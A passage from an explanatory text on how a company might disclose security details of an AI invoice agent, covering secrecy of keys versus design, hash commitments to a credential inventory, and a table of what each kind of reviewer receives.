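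Saltzer and Schroeder also argued in their 1975 paper that a protection mechanism should rely on secret keys or passwords rather than a secret design, because keys and passwords are easier to protect and replace. By this standard, the invoice company can safely tell people that a firewall blocks the container by default and that a clerk approves every payment. It should keep a fault secret until it has fixed it, after which it has much less reason to. Weaknesses in monitoring are harder to handle because some may take months to fix or have no complete fix. The company can reasonably keep those secret for longer, as long as somebody sets a date to reconsider.

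A company can also commit itself to an inventory without publishing it. It adds a long random value to the file, computes a hash of the whole file and publishes the hash. The random value prevents outsiders from guessing likely contents and checking them against the hash. If a dispute arises, the company gives the file to an auditor, who recomputes the hash. A match shows that nobody has altered the file since the hash was published, though not that the file was accurate or complete.

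For the invoice agent, the company could divide the material among its readers like this.

| Reader | What they receive | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers and the public | The claim, its dates and exclusions, the verdict, the hash, and what access the reviewer had | Whether the claim is clear and still in force |
| Bank and model vendor | The same, plus the entries about their own services | Whether the company has described their settings correctly |
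| Auditors | The full safety case, inventory and evidence | Whether each step follows, and whether the public version leaves out anything important |
| Reviewer on site | The same, plus permission to inspect the machines and run probes | Whether the inventory matches the running system |

None of these readers needs a working credential from the file, so the inventory can identify a token by its issuer, scope, storage location and hash. If the on-site reviewer finds a token in the container, she can compute its hash and look for that hash in the inventory. If it isn't there, step 1 has failed again.
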